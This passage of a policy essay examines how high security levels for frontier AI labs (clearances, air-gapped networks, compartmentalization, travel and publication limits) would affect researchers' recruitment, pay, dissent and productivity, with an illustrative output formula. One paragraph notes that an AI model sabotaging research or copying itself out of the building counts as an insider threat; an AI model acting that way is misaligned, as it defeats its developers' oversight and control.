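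Recruiting replacements from abroad has also become harder. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It fell by 80% in the last year alone, so a year earlier it was down by only about 45%. This decline happened without a clearance rule for AI companies, and such a rule would give foreign researchers another reason to work elsewhere.

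### The wait

Even if the engineer were a citizen, she would have to wait for a clearance. An average Top Secret case took around eight months in early 2025, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most US clearances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Someone hired for her knowledge of the newest methods might therefore find that they were out of date by the time she was cleared.

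The wait could be longer if the government ordered checks on every laboratory at once, since thousands of people would join the queue. It could be shorter for people whose cases officials considered urgent. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes faster clearances for key people in the industry and a screening process that accounts for how quickly companies need to hire. The Task Force would allow provisional access, with extra safeguards, while a check was under way. Without some form of provisional access, a company would have to choose between stopping its existing projects and letting unvetted people continue them.

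The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the government's current hiring and clearance processes could not bring in outside AI experts fast enough in a national security crisis. If the government took over an AI programme and many of the staff left, it would have trouble replacing them.

### Working behind an air gap

The Task Force's research network would be air-gapped, meaning it would have no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The engineer would use it only inside a guarded area called a Red Zone, where at least two cleared people must always be present. Anyone below the highest of the five tiers would need a constant escort.

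Every terminal on the network is inside a Red Zone, so an ordinary researcher would need either the highest clearance or an escort all day. That may be workable for a few dozen people who maintain the servers, but it would be extremely demanding for a research staff of several hundred. The Task Force calls the draft preliminary and may well relax this requirement.

Small tasks would take longer too. Code would have to pass tests and be digitally signed before it could run on the systems that hold the weights. Data from outside would wait for automatic screening and then human review. At SL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also forbid AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. A frontier company could run its own model inside the air gap, so this ban would hurt smaller firms more.

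Isolation could also reduce the computing power a company can use for a single model. The Task Force limits how much data can leave the building that holds the weights, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that spread one training run over several sites might have to stop doing so, or carry disks between the sites to synchronise them, perhaps once a day. The Task Force lists this as an unsolved problem.

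Compartmentalization would be the hardest rule for researchers to work under. At SL5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit this is especially difficult in AI, where people often combine ideas from several areas. Physicists at Los Alamos complained about much milder restrictions.

These descriptions make a large loss of speed believable, but they give no figures for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the rules to become noticeable at SL3 and to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate" at SL4 and SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts severe effects on recruitment, retention and research speed. Measurement may have to wait for future research. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as a possible project with the Task Force's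 leaders.

Only one of the twenty experts behind the RAND levels for methods listed AI research as an area of expertise, so they were also not the best people to judge lost productivity. They mostly agreed that the highest levels would be costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that much protection.

### Travel, pay and leaving

At SL4 the engineer would have to follow strict rules on foreign travel, work remotely only from approved places, and let the company review her publications and social media. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* mentions needing approval before attending a scientific conference abroad. These limits would resemble those China already places on some AI staff, except that an American company would probably write them into a contract.

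Some restrictions would still apply after the engineer resigned, because she would take her knowledge with her. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a company there can forbid her to reveal its secrets but can do little to stop her joining a rival. If the government vetted staff at every laboratory, she might be able to take her clearance to another one but find it much harder to move to a foreign company or an ordinary start-up.

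Her pay would depend on how much control the state took. At levels 3 and 4 the company would still employ her and could pay extra for the inconvenience. At level 5 she might move to the ordinary federal pay scale, which stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers can earn, and a takeover might make her shares worthless. The government could avoid its own pay scale by hiring a contractor to run the programme. Nevo suggests such an arrangement for secure data centres, modelled on the Energy Department's national laboratories.

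### Whether staff would accept it

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed people in the American AI industry and found that most felt positive or neutral about projects funded by the Defense Department. They were more willing to work on projects with a humanitarian purpose. But the survey is old, and people who would work on a military project may not accept the military deciding whom they can talk to.

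Staff have objected to particular military uses. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. A senior manager at OpenAI then resigned over its own agreement with the Pentagon. These protests show that many employees care how the military uses their models, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and very few resigned.

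Suspicion may lead researchers from China to leave. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The United States kept Yao because he could move to another American company. If the government had imposed the same security rules on all American AI companies, he would have had to look abroad or leave the field to avoid them.

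In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is about controlling how fast AI improves and does not ask for a state takeover or military control. IFP, a think tank that assessed the letter's argument, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. A signatory could want the government to be able to slow AI down and still refuse to work for a secret government project, particularly one meant to speed it up.

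### An illustrative calculation

The following example is illustrative. It shows how losses of staff and productivity could combine, and how far extra computing power might make up for them. None of the numbers is a forecast. Let research output compared with before be

r = p × k^a × c^(1−a)

Here k is the share of staff who remain, c is computing power relative to before, and p is how productive the work is under the security rules. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on people relative to computing. Economists often use similar formulas for factories, with labour and machines as the inputs.

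Suppose half the staff leave or fail vetting (k = 0.5), security makes everything 20% less productive (p = 0.8), and people and computing matter equally (a = 0.5). The remaining staff can do about 71% of the original work, because the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. Multiplying by 0.8 reduces research speed to about 57% of its original level. Doubling the computing power raises it to 80%, and restoring the original speed takes about 3.1 times the original computing power.

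With the same losses, the result depends heavily on a:

| Weight of staff (a) | Output, same computing | Output, double computing | Computing needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 19.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 3.1 times |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.4 times |

A government could therefore believe either that strict security would cripple AI research or that buying a moderate number of chips would offset the damage, depending on which row it thought was right. The true value of a is unknown. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it is not publicly established how far computing power limits frontier research.

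The evidence Scher collects suggests that the relative importance of researchers and computing power differs between stages of research. One study found that researchers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. At that stage, researchers' ability matters more than access to a data centre. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes much more computing power.

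The formula also leaves out several things that could make the damage worse. It treats all staff as interchangeable, although losing the only person who understands a training system could stop a project. It assumes that chips can always replace people, an assumption that must fail at some point. If every American company lost half its staff at once, there would not be enough chips for them all to triple their computing power.

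It may overstate the damage in one respect, because officials and managers would try hardest to keep the most valuable people, and half the staff chosen that way would get more done than half chosen at random.

### AI in place of researchers

As AI does more of the research, *a* falls, and losing people matters less. The evidence for this shift became much stronger in 2026. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reported in November that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models could handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

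These results measure only performance on tasks, and a model that can finish a day's programming may still be poor at choosing what to study. IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI development. Even so, a government considering strict vetting in late 2026 would have less reason to fear staff losses than one considering the same rules two years earlier.

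Companies might even want fewer people with access to their secrets. In April 2025 Dean forecast that the leading American company would have about 2,000 employees with broad access to its recent methods in 2026. He expected automation and government pressure to reduce that number to 200 in 2027 and then to about 100, but he thought one of the 200 would probably still be a spy or someone under coercion. In the formula, keeping a tenth of the staff cuts output to 32% of its former level if a is 0.5, but only to 79% if a is 0.1, before counting any loss of productivity.

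Automation does less to offset the output lost to the rules themselves. In the formula, p applies to all the work, so even if research no longer depended on people, output would still be 0.8 without more computing power. AI systems doing the research would have to work behind the same air gap and use the same screened data. But commuting and missing conferences would not affect them, so p might also rise as they replaced people. The Task Force designed its standard mainly for a company close to automating its research, where most of the work could happen inside the sealed network.

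Replacing people with AI does not remove the insider problem. The Task Force also regards an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the building as an insider threat. A company that replaced 1,000 engineers with AI would have fewer people to vet, but it would also lose staff who could notice the AI misbehaving.

### Who would leave first

The rules would exclude foreign nationals before anyone could resign. Of those allowed to stay, the people with the best outside offers would find it easiest to leave. The German rocket engineers in Egypt, for example, left when jobs opened at home. People who value publishing would also have a strong reason to leave, since they would lose much of their standing among other scientists. Those who remained would more likely be citizens who like their pay, can tolerate secrecy, or believe strongly in the programme.

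Safety researchers are harder to predict. The LessWrong post against violence predicted that the most careful people would leave, and some of them would surely object to a secret race. Others have argued for tighter security, because a stolen model could end up with careless people and a poorly secured one might escape. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Researchers who hold this view might accept a polygraph more readily than colleagues who think the dangers are exaggerated.

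Even those who stayed might find safety work harder. Some of it involves examining a model's internal workings, which requires direct access to the weights, so the people doing it would face the strictest security rules. Much of the expertise is also outside the companies. The Institute for Law & AI mentions universities, independent researchers and specialised non-profit groups, and many of these experts would lose access unless the government cleared them too.

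Security monitoring could also discourage dissent. The federal guidance that the Task Force reproduces lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues among possible warning signs of insider crime. Someone who repeatedly tells managers that a model is unsafe may fit that description. The guidance notes the privacy problem and recommends involving lawyers, but an engineer whose job depends on her clearance might still stay quiet rather than trust them to handle her case carefully.

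Staff can still dissent under secrecy if the rules provide for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from SL2 upwards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further and describes how a government-run programme should handle objections. Staff could raise safety concerns through a channel that has to resolve them, and someone else would represent them so that they could remain anonymous. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Whistleblower law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

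These are sensible protections, but some require legislation from Congress, and a government that took control in a hurry after an attack would have little time to set them up. Staff would also lose an informal way to object. More than 1,100 people from competing companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier" because they were free to discuss it with each other and sign it publicly. Under the SL4 rules on publications and social media, each might have needed their employer's permission.
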